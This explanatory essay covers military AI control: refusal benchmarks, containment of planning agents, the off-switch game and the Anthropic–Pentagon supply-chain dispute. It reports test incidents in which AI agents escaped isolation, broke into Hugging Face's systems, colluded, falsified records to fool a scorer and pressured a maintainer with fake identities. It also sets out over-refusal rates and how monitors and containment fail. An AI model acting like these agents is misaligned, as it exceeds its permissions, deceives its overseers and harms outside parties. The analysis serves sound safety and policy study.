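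Models refused almost no questions in a second test. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The highest refusal rate listed is 1.7 per cent, or about nine questions. They had reviewed the questions to avoid violent content. They counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal, so the figure may include garbled answers. DeepSeek R1, which refused least often in the veterans' test, declined questions in nine of this test's twelve categories.

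The few refusals still matter because they tended to concern serious subjects, such as when soldiers may attack and how they must treat detainees. Two models declined questions about weapons control status, apparently because of words like "engage" rather than anything unlawful in the request.

The best models in this test chose the correct answer 95.4 per cent of the time and the worst 81.1 per cent. One question described an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct option was that the harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that the attackers must take feasible precautions. A model can pick that option from a list without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive in a particular attack. A machine would have to make that judgement before refusing to carry out the attack.

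Both tests used questions that their makers considered legitimate, so they measure mistaken refusals and not the share of unlawful orders a model would refuse. A model that refuses 95 per cent of legitimate questions might also refuse most criminal ones, but only because it refuses nearly everything.

The veterans' test also shows how a machine can acquire refusals that its users did not choose. EdgeRunner had built one of its models by tuning OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for military work. The original model refused 97.0 per cent of the veterans' questions and the military version refused 96.7 per cent, so FitzGerald and colleagues had inherited almost all of the refusals from the original.

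## Can a system that plans for itself be contained?

The language models in those tests only answered questions. An AI agent uses such a model to form a plan, then carries it out with other software, such as databases, email or a system that assigns drones. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, from Project Ploughshares, gives the example of a holiday, where a generative tool suggests the best time to visit Italy, while an agent books the flights, reserves the hotel and adjusts the itinerary. Some agents can also create sub-agents to do part of the work, as TechInformed notes.

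American military staffs now have AI agents. In June 2026 the Department of Defense, which calls itself the Department of War, announced a set of them called Agent Network. According to its *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, but do not select or strike targets on their own. In its January strategy, the Department of War (2026) had described the project's scope as running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The two descriptions are compatible if agents prepare each step and officers order it.

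### An order without steps

Suppose an officer tells an agent to find a mobile missile launcher before dawn and plan a strike on it, without saying which databases to search, which drones to redirect or which units to ask. The Naval Postgraduate School's pre-launch check would not work, because the agent makes its plan as it goes and changes it whenever a step fails. A flight-safety monitor could not help either, because no instrument measures whether a plan is what the officer meant.

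Suppose the agent asks for an ally's satellite images and is refused. A human officer would probably see that someone with authority had made a decision, and would appeal or give up. The agent may treat the refusal as just another failed step and look for an alternative. The same persistence might lead it to another source of images, which is what its commander wants, or to a way around the ally's access controls, which could cause a diplomatic crisis. The agent can do this without being hostile or wanting freedom, while pursuing exactly the goal its commander set.

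### What each limit costs

Containment means limiting what a system can reach or change, whatever it tries to do. CISA (2026), the American civilian cyber agency, worked with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom on guidance for AI agents, published that May. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* lists isolation, strict privilege controls, continuous monitoring, gradual deployment and human approval for high-impact actions among the guidance's recommendations. All of these measures make an agent less useful to a commander.

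An isolated network has no connection to the internet or to other military networks, so an agent confined to one lacks current data. If staff load new intelligence every six hours, a launcher that drives at 40 km/h can be 240 km from its last recorded position. A one-way link that lets data in but not out would keep the agent's data current, but the agent could not send a drone to look again. The enemy could also plant misleading text in the incoming data.

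Limiting AI agents' permissions makes it harder for them to coordinate. An essay in War on the Rocks predicts that agents for planners, logisticians and intelligence officers will work together to produce solutions in seconds. If the planning agent has no access to data on fuel stocks, it may propose a strike by aircraft that have no fuel. But access to many sources also creates a risk, as a software executive explains in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. An agent that can read maintenance, supply, readiness and deployment records could work out which units will be weakest over the next 60 days. An enemy who got into the agent could ask for that assessment, even though no single document contains it.

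Designers can also leave out any direct path from the model's output to a weapon. The agent proposes a strike, and an officer enters the order at a console that the agent cannot operate. The delay is most harmful against targets that appear only briefly. It matters little in missile defence, because a ship's gun already has its own, much simpler software and does not need an agent. The separation has to be in the wiring or in a device that the agent cannot reprogram, since an agent with enough access could change a software setting.

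Logging every action uses storage, radio capacity and, above all, people's time. If an agent takes 2,000 actions an hour and a reader needs five seconds for each, one reader can check only 720 an hour, so each agent would need nearly three readers. In practice, another program has to read most of the log and alert a person, and that program can miss things.

Requiring a person to approve consequential steps slows a system down, though often less than one might expect. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, says one agent cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, and another cut the time for a report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. If an officer spent five minutes checking that report, the total would be six and a half minutes, about a third of the original time. The delay matters more when the enemy's software attacks at machine speed. The Army's Project Griffin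 is meant to respond to network attacks without needing an operator to step in immediately, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) proposes giving agents more latitude in gathering intelligence but requiring immediate human approval for designating and attacking targets. Annett and Giordano accept the delay in exchange for better judgement. Requiring approval at these points is sensible, but it does not answer their later complaint that final approval comes too late.

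An army can apply these limits only to agents it knows about. A defence intelligence security official said in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) that people across the department can build their own agents. The official called tracking each agent's performance a major challenge and expected governing them all to be nearly impossible.

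### The off-switch game

Containment would be easier if the machine had a reason to accept it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which a machine would leave its own off switch alone. In the game, a robot aims to do what is best for its human supervisor but does not know exactly what that is. It can act at once and bypass the supervisor, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the supervisor either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

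Suppose the robot thinks that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

A perfect supervisor would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The robot gains 6 by waiting, because the supervisor's choice tells it something about the action that it did not know.

Real supervisors make mistakes. If the supervisor errs at rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

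0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*.

This exceeds 1 as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 0.46. A robot with this much doubt should therefore defer even to a supervisor who is slightly better than a coin toss. The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect supervisor | Gain from deferring | Supervisor error rate at which the robot stops deferring |
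|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 6 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | Any error at all |

A robot that is certain its planned action is good gains nothing by waiting for a perfect supervisor's approval, because it expects the supervisor to agree. If the supervisor sometimes makes mistakes, the robot expects that waiting can only make the outcome worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler does not.

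An overconfident robot may bypass its supervisor when it should defer. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −20 and no action 0. The action has a 70 per cent chance of being good, but the robot estimates 99 per cent, and the supervisor errs 10 per cent of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and deferring about 8.9, so it bypasses the supervisor. But acting is really worth only 1, and deferring 5.7. Anyone who could convince such a robot that its supervisors were incompetent or impostors would also give it a reason to ignore them.

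A designer cannot solve this by making the machine doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from, which is large for planning agents. The game also leaves out the time spent waiting. In the original example with a 10 per cent error rate, acting becomes better than waiting once the delay reduces the value of the outcome by more than 4.7, as it easily could when a missile is approaching the ship.

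The game has a single round, and the supervisor is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that with other sources, the robot might disable its switch, consult them and then decide. A later version, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), also found that a machine supervised by a fallible human will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

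The assumption furthest from current practice is that the machine is trying to do what is best for its supervisor. Developers often train agents to earn a score. An agent pursuing only a score treats a stop order as a lower score, rather than as evidence that the action was bad.

### Two test incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be working on hacking exercises in isolation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, obtained some private data from Hugging Face and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's customer data was not affected.

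Several safeguards failed or were missing. OpenAI had tested the isolation, but it had unknown flaws. Neither the protections OpenAI applies to its public products nor the programs that monitor a model's written reasoning were in place. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Staff had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the May incident was.

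Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the case on behalf of two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In their recorded reasoning, the agents described the attack as outside their task and unethical, but most joined anyway. The agents' main purpose was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

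The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a smaller case in its own tests that month. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

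AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so the agents did not break out of anything. Nobody was watching the runs live. The activity began on 25 July, and a general security alarm revealed it on the 28th. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21 per cent, must therefore have included at least one. That percentage may be misleading, because some later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI also warns that it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

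### From test computers to weapons

Neither incident involved a weapon, and the tests encouraged this kind of behaviour in ways that ordinary work does not. The agents were assigned to hack, their safeguards were weaker than usual, and some of their tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents were trying to pass a test, unlike Skynet, the fictional defence network that turns on humanity.

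The incidents therefore can't be used to estimate how often a military agent would exceed its orders. They also give no reason to think that a Harpy or a ship's defensive gun might do so, since those weapons have no general ability to plan or write software. The closest military equivalents are cyber agents. In October 2026 Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said that the command's agents help secure, defend and attack networks, with a human in the loop for all of their work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*.

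Still, impossible tasks are common in war. The launcher the officer wants found before dawn may have left the area, or may never have existed. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up and that some took greater risks the longer they worked. A targeting agent that behaved the same way might search systems it had no permission to enter, or identify a lorry as the launcher because reporting a target counts as success.

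The second possibility is more worrying because it would need no break-in. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents looked for ways to make a forbidden solution appear legitimate, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified records of actions, all on a small scale. The agents were trying to deceive an automatic scorer, and there is no sign that they had human readers in mind. But if a military agent falsified its evidence similarly, an officer could check the file carefully and still approve the wrong strike. The log should therefore come from a separate system that the agent cannot write to, and the officer needs at least one source that the agent did not handle.

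AISI also could not determine in which cases its agents knew they were acting on real targets. Military staffs use the same screens and message formats in exercises as in war. An agent that is more likely to break rules when it classifies a situation as a simulation would be dangerous in a real operation that looks like an exercise.

### Walls and training

After the Hugging Face incident, CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the company had concluded alignment had failed as much as security. Alignment means training a model to behave as its developers intend. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers said that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

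The main advantage of containment is that it works even if nobody knows the agent's goals. But an agent can't do useful work without some channel to the outside, and if it keeps searching, it may find a flaw that the builders missed. Containment also doesn't stop harm that passes through a permitted channel, such as a false target in a report that the agent is supposed to write.

Trained restraint can cover those gaps, because an agent that stops when a task is impossible does not search for flaws or invent a launcher. But it is hard to know whether the restraint will hold. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part in the attack. Another noted that an action was unauthorised and paused, but resumed when a fellow agent with no authority to approve it posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An enemy could send the same message, so a military agent should accept orders only if software outside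 the model confirms that they carry a valid code.

A rough calculation shows the value of using both. If agents make 50,000 runs and try to cross a limit in 1 run in 100, they will make 500 attempts.

| Protection | Attempts | Expected breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 500 | 500 |
| Containment that stops 99 per cent of attempts | 500 | 5 |
| Restraint that makes attempts 100 times rarer | 5 | 5 |
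| Both | 5 | 0.05 |

These figures are invented, but a hundredfold reduction is plausible. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the test could fall by more than a factor of 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. In July one agent's discovery opened the way for hundreds of others, and a more capable model may be better at finding both flaws and reasons to use them.

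Eubank says that none of the Army's agents have strayed so far, and he wants to loosen their limits step by step. A clean record under tight limits is weak evidence about looser ones, because the agents have had few chances to stray. Even if conditions stay the same, 300 runs without a violation are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true violation rate as high as about 1 in 100. To support a claim that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, the Army would need roughly 30,000 clean runs. It could collect them more safely by first expanding what agents may read and draft, and by using a copy of the network to test each new power to act, including on some tasks that have no solution.

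## Who controls the software, the commander or the company?

An AI agent's restraint comes from the company that trains it, and the army that uses the agent may know little about that training. The company can also influence the agent after selling it. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes how a supplier can narrow what an army does without formal authority over it or any ill will. The supplier can forbid some uses in the contract, train the model to refuse them, change the model's behaviour with an update, or suspend the service. Officers may be unable to find out why a model withheld an answer, because only the supplier knows. Officers who use one company's model every day may also come to treat its limits as normal.

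Armies run some of their software on isolated networks that the supplier cannot reach. Isolation weakens some of these influences and leaves others intact.

| Means of influence | What the supplier does | Effect on an isolated government network |
|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | Forbids certain uses in the contract | Still binding, but the supplier cannot see or block a breach |
| Trained refusals | Trains the model to decline certain requests | Unchanged, because the refusals are part of the model |
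| Updates | Supplies a new version that behaves differently | None until the army installs the new version |
| Technical support | Sends engineers to fix faults and adapt the model | Lasts as long as the army needs the help |
| Withdrawal | Stops supplying the model | The installed copy keeps running, but gets no successor |

Of the limits a company can place on its model, trained refusals survive best when the model runs on an isolated network. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Anthropic's AI model Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If the agency had been using Claude on an isolated network, it might have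 had to wait for a new model, because Anthropic cannot alter a model it has already delivered to such a network.

A supplier's withdrawal takes effect slowly on such a network. A frozen copy of a model answers questions just as well the day after the supplier leaves. But nobody corrects the faults that users find in it, and after a year or two an enemy may have something much better.

### Two exclusions and a deadline

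Licence terms caused the best-known dispute of this kind, between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

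In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In a memo on 9 January 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

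Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept.

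The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", ordered the designation, and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March the department's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

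Anthropic's rival OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the president's order, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. In an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just won the business Anthropic had lost, so his memo is weak evidence of what the Pentagon may do with OpenAI's models. Hegseth's January memo is better evidence of the terms suppliers now face, because it covers every AI contract.

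### The alleged kill switch

To justify the designation, the department first argued that Anthropic could interfere with Claude remotely. Michael wrote in a four-page memo on 2 March that the company might disable the model or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In a declaration to the court on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the military's use of Claude before or during an operation.

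Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told the court that no such kill switch exists. Once Anthropic hands over the model, the company has no access to it and cannot alter it, shut it down or read what the department's staff type into it. The version for national security users includes a program that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the program cannot block anything. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before the department approves it.

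The department offered no evidence against this account. Michael's next declaration, a week after his first, discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". Ramasamy works for Anthropic, so his word alone would not settle the matter, but the department controls the networks Claude runs on and was well placed to contradict him.

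The government's remaining fear was that Anthropic might supply a model with hidden faults. Its lawyers told the court in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. If a model misbehaves on 1 request in 100,000, a test of 10,000 random requests has only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. If a saboteur has tied the misbehaviour to a secret phrase, even a much larger test would probably miss it.

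But the same problem applies to every company's models, and the department conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Government lawyers also told the court that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. That position is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because a poisoned model could insert faults into the code it wrote.

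### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief, and the company had to challenge them in separate courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
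| First ruling | 26 March: the court suspends the government's measures | 8 April: the court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, by two judges to one |
| Last reported position | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The designation stands, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin in California issued an injunction in March, rejecting what she called the "Orwellian notion" that the law allowed the government to brand an American company a potential adversary in this way. The injunction did not require the department to use Claude.

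Lin's August ruling went further, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the law is aimed at covert sabotage, so it does not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The government's behaviour strongly supported her conclusion. Three days before ordering the designation, Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, and Michael was still trying to close a deal the day after it.

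The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more willing to defer to the department. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In September the majority held that the 2018 act does not require hostile intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that, in the majority's view, the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company cannot alter the model after delivery. Losing the kill-switch claim therefore did not defeat the government's case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the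 majority also relied on the possibility of future updates.

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at a health agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential military operation would break its terms. Lin had given incidents of this kind little weight. The health agency was using the commercial model instead of the government one. In the military incident before her, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude in a conversation with a contractor. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

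The courts also disagreed about the motive. Lin found that the government was retaliating for speech, while the appeals court's majority found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the 2018 act as requiring malicious intent.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse wrote that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive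 in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

In the California case, the government's appeal against the March injunction was on hold until the Washington ruling. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports no further action in California after the permanent injunction. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude under FASCSA, although it broke another law by trying to do so.

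Judge Lin accepted that the department may choose its suppliers and drop Anthropic through ordinary procurement. The appeals court decided only that Hegseth could lawfully treat the company as a risk. Neither court decided who should set the limits on military AI, or whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

### Who should set the limits?

The best argument for the government is that voters can remove a president who misuses the army, but not a company's chief executive. Amodei himself wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Commanders also cannot base plans on permission that might not come. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of their limits. Such a call would be unworkable in the middle of a battle, though Lin found no evidence that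 the company wanted any role in operations beyond its usage terms.

If a command system combines software from five companies, each with its own list of forbidden uses, an officer has to comply with all five lists. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to suppliers keeping control over lawful uses of technology on which a mission depends.

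The best argument for Anthropic is that a maker may know better than its customer where a product fails. Amodei told the department that the exclusions came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". An engineer who rates a bridge for 40 tonnes need not sign a contract that allows 60-tonne tanks to cross it, even though driving a tank over a bridge is lawful. Likewise, even if the law permits a commander to use an autonomous weapon, its software may still fail to recognise a civilian.

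This argument supports the exclusion of autonomous weapons better than the exclusion of surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which would be a fault in the product. But its main complaint was that the law had not kept up with AI, and in a democracy changing the law is Congress's job. Until then, the company can still decline to take part, as a printer can decline to print a pamphlet.

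The two arguments are compatible if the company states its limits before the sale and the government can buy elsewhere. Anthropic stated its limits openly, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The government's complaint would be much stronger if nobody knew about the refusal until a battle, or if nobody could replace the company. Hegseth said he had many other vendors. Yet he also wanted up to six more months of service from a company he called a security risk, which suggests that Claude was not easy to replace.

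### Models that can be replaced

Wei and Shu think armies should design their systems so that no supplier's terms matter this much. They call this aim "decision sovereignty", which a state has if it controls which outputs may inform which actions, which model handles which task, when to change versions, when the system refuses or escalates a request, what it records, and who gives final approval. A state can have a person in the loop and still lack this control, because a supplier's model may already have removed some of the options.

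In this design, commercial models supply analysis, and software that the state owns does everything else. If an officer asks whether a convoy is military, the system first labels each image with its source and reliability. One or more models assess the images and return their answers in a common format, so that the rest of the system does not depend on any one company's model. The state's software checks the confidence of the answers and applies the rules for that kind of mission. People review the result, and only an authorised officer can turn it into an order. A log records the model, its version and every human intervention.

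The design should give the models' outputs four properties:

- **Contestable:** the officer can reject the answer without bringing the work to a halt.
- **Traceable:** the officer can see which model, version, data and rules produced it.
- **Escalated when doubtful:** an ambiguous or high-stakes case goes automatically to a more senior reviewer.
- **Unable to execute itself:** no output can directly trigger an attack.

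The last property closely resembles Anthropic's exclusion of autonomous warfare. But under a contract the government needs the company's consent to remove the limit, while Wei and Shu's design lets the government remove it alone. This arrangement satisfies the democratic argument but takes away an outside check, which would matter most if the government abused its power.

The design deals well with updates and withdrawal, because the army can keep a model version it trusts, return to it if a new one performs poorly, and switch suppliers if one leaves. It deals less well with trained refusals, because the state's software cannot make a model answer. It can only send the question to another commercial model, which is not a complete remedy because that model may refuse as well. In the veterans' deliberately difficult test, Claude 4.5 Opus refused about 45 per cent of the questions and Gemini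 3 Flash about 55 per cent. If their refusals were unrelated, both would refuse about 25 per cent of the questions. If they tended to refuse the same ones, the share could be as high as 45 per cent.

Replacing a model also requires preparation. Suppose the state's software passes on any identification with a confidence score above 0.9. With the old model, those identifications might be right 95 per cent of the time, and with the new one only 80 per cent. The difference would not show in the common format, since both models' scores would be above 0.9. The army would need to test each spare model in advance, set separate thresholds for it and let staff practise with it, all of which costs money even if the main supplier never leaves.

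Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual rather than experimental, and they withhold the details of their own system as trade secrets, so readers can't tell from the paper how well the system would work. They usefully suggest that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. An army could test this by disconnecting the main model without warning halfway through an exercise, then counting how many tasks the staff still finished on time and how many more mistakes they made.

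## Do laws and official reviews secure human control?

Governments can write their own rules to limit autonomous weapons instead of relying on a supplier's contract. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. It binds everyone in the department, but it is an internal order, so the department's leaders can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

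### From proposal to fielding

Suppose the Army wants a drone that hunts armoured vehicles without an operator. Before formal development starts, the Army needs approval from the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before fielding the drone, which means making it available for operational use, but this time the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers and testing officials supports the reviewers.

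| Subject | What officials must verify before development | What officials must verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgment | Demonstrations have shown that the system, doctrine and training allow this |
| Limits on attacks | The design keeps attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or makes the weapon stop or ask, and accounts for risks to non-targets | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
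| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Protections are in place, and a monitoring regime can identify changes in surroundings, data or use |
| Correction | Plans for testing exist | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
| Operators | No separate check | Training is adequate, and displays are easy to understand and show how to switch functions on and off |
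| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

The officials can approve development based on a design and a plan, but they need demonstrations and test results to approve fielding. The drone must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer covers it.

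Four kinds of weapon do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to select their own targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects such as missiles;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again by firing only at objects;
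- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

Weapons that are exempt from needing the senior officials' consent still need testing, a legal review and ordinary procurement approval. The exemptions cover a ship's defensive gun, but not the hunting drone or any autonomous weapon meant to attack people.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the armed forces intend to use them. A drone like the Altius, which may be able to select its own targets, avoids senior review if its users intend to attack only targets that an operator has chosen. Officials have to document that judgement, and a commander is not allowed to use the drone autonomously later without specific approval. But if switching the drone to autonomous use takes only a new setting, little except the commander's obedience prevents it.

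The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would not cover an AI agent that attacks networks. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, which may leave out an agent that proposes targets to a headquarters. Just Security found it unclear where such planning agents belong.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's section on testing. The directive does not require the department to publish approvals, refusals or waivers, so outsiders cannot tell from the directive how strict the reviewers are.

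### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does, and it sets out how to get approval for weapons that need no human input after activation. So a person has to make judgements about using the weapon, but not necessarily about each target.

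Official statements have helped sustain the belief. When Bloomberg asked about the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine, an official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV. That may well describe current practice. Just Security knew of no report that American forces had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon. But the Pentagon could change its practice without breaking the directive, and the doctrine suggests that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI but does not supply them.

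The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates.

Reviewers could disagree about the drones that met the refugee column. One could reasonably find enough human judgment in the limits their commander set before launch, although nobody was in a position to judge what was on the road when the refugees arrived. Another could object that two hours is too long to go without checking again. The standard's wording supports either conclusion, so how strict it is depends on who applies it.

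The June 2026 presidential memorandum that ordered an update of the directive calls for reliable, controllable AI but also for faster adoption (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). Its 90-day deadline passed in early September, and no replacement appeared to be public by early December, leaving the 2023 version as the latest available.

### Ten projects out of more than 300

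The reviews also need staff. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on how the Pentagon applies its "responsible AI" principles. These include six tenets from a 2021 memo, which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.

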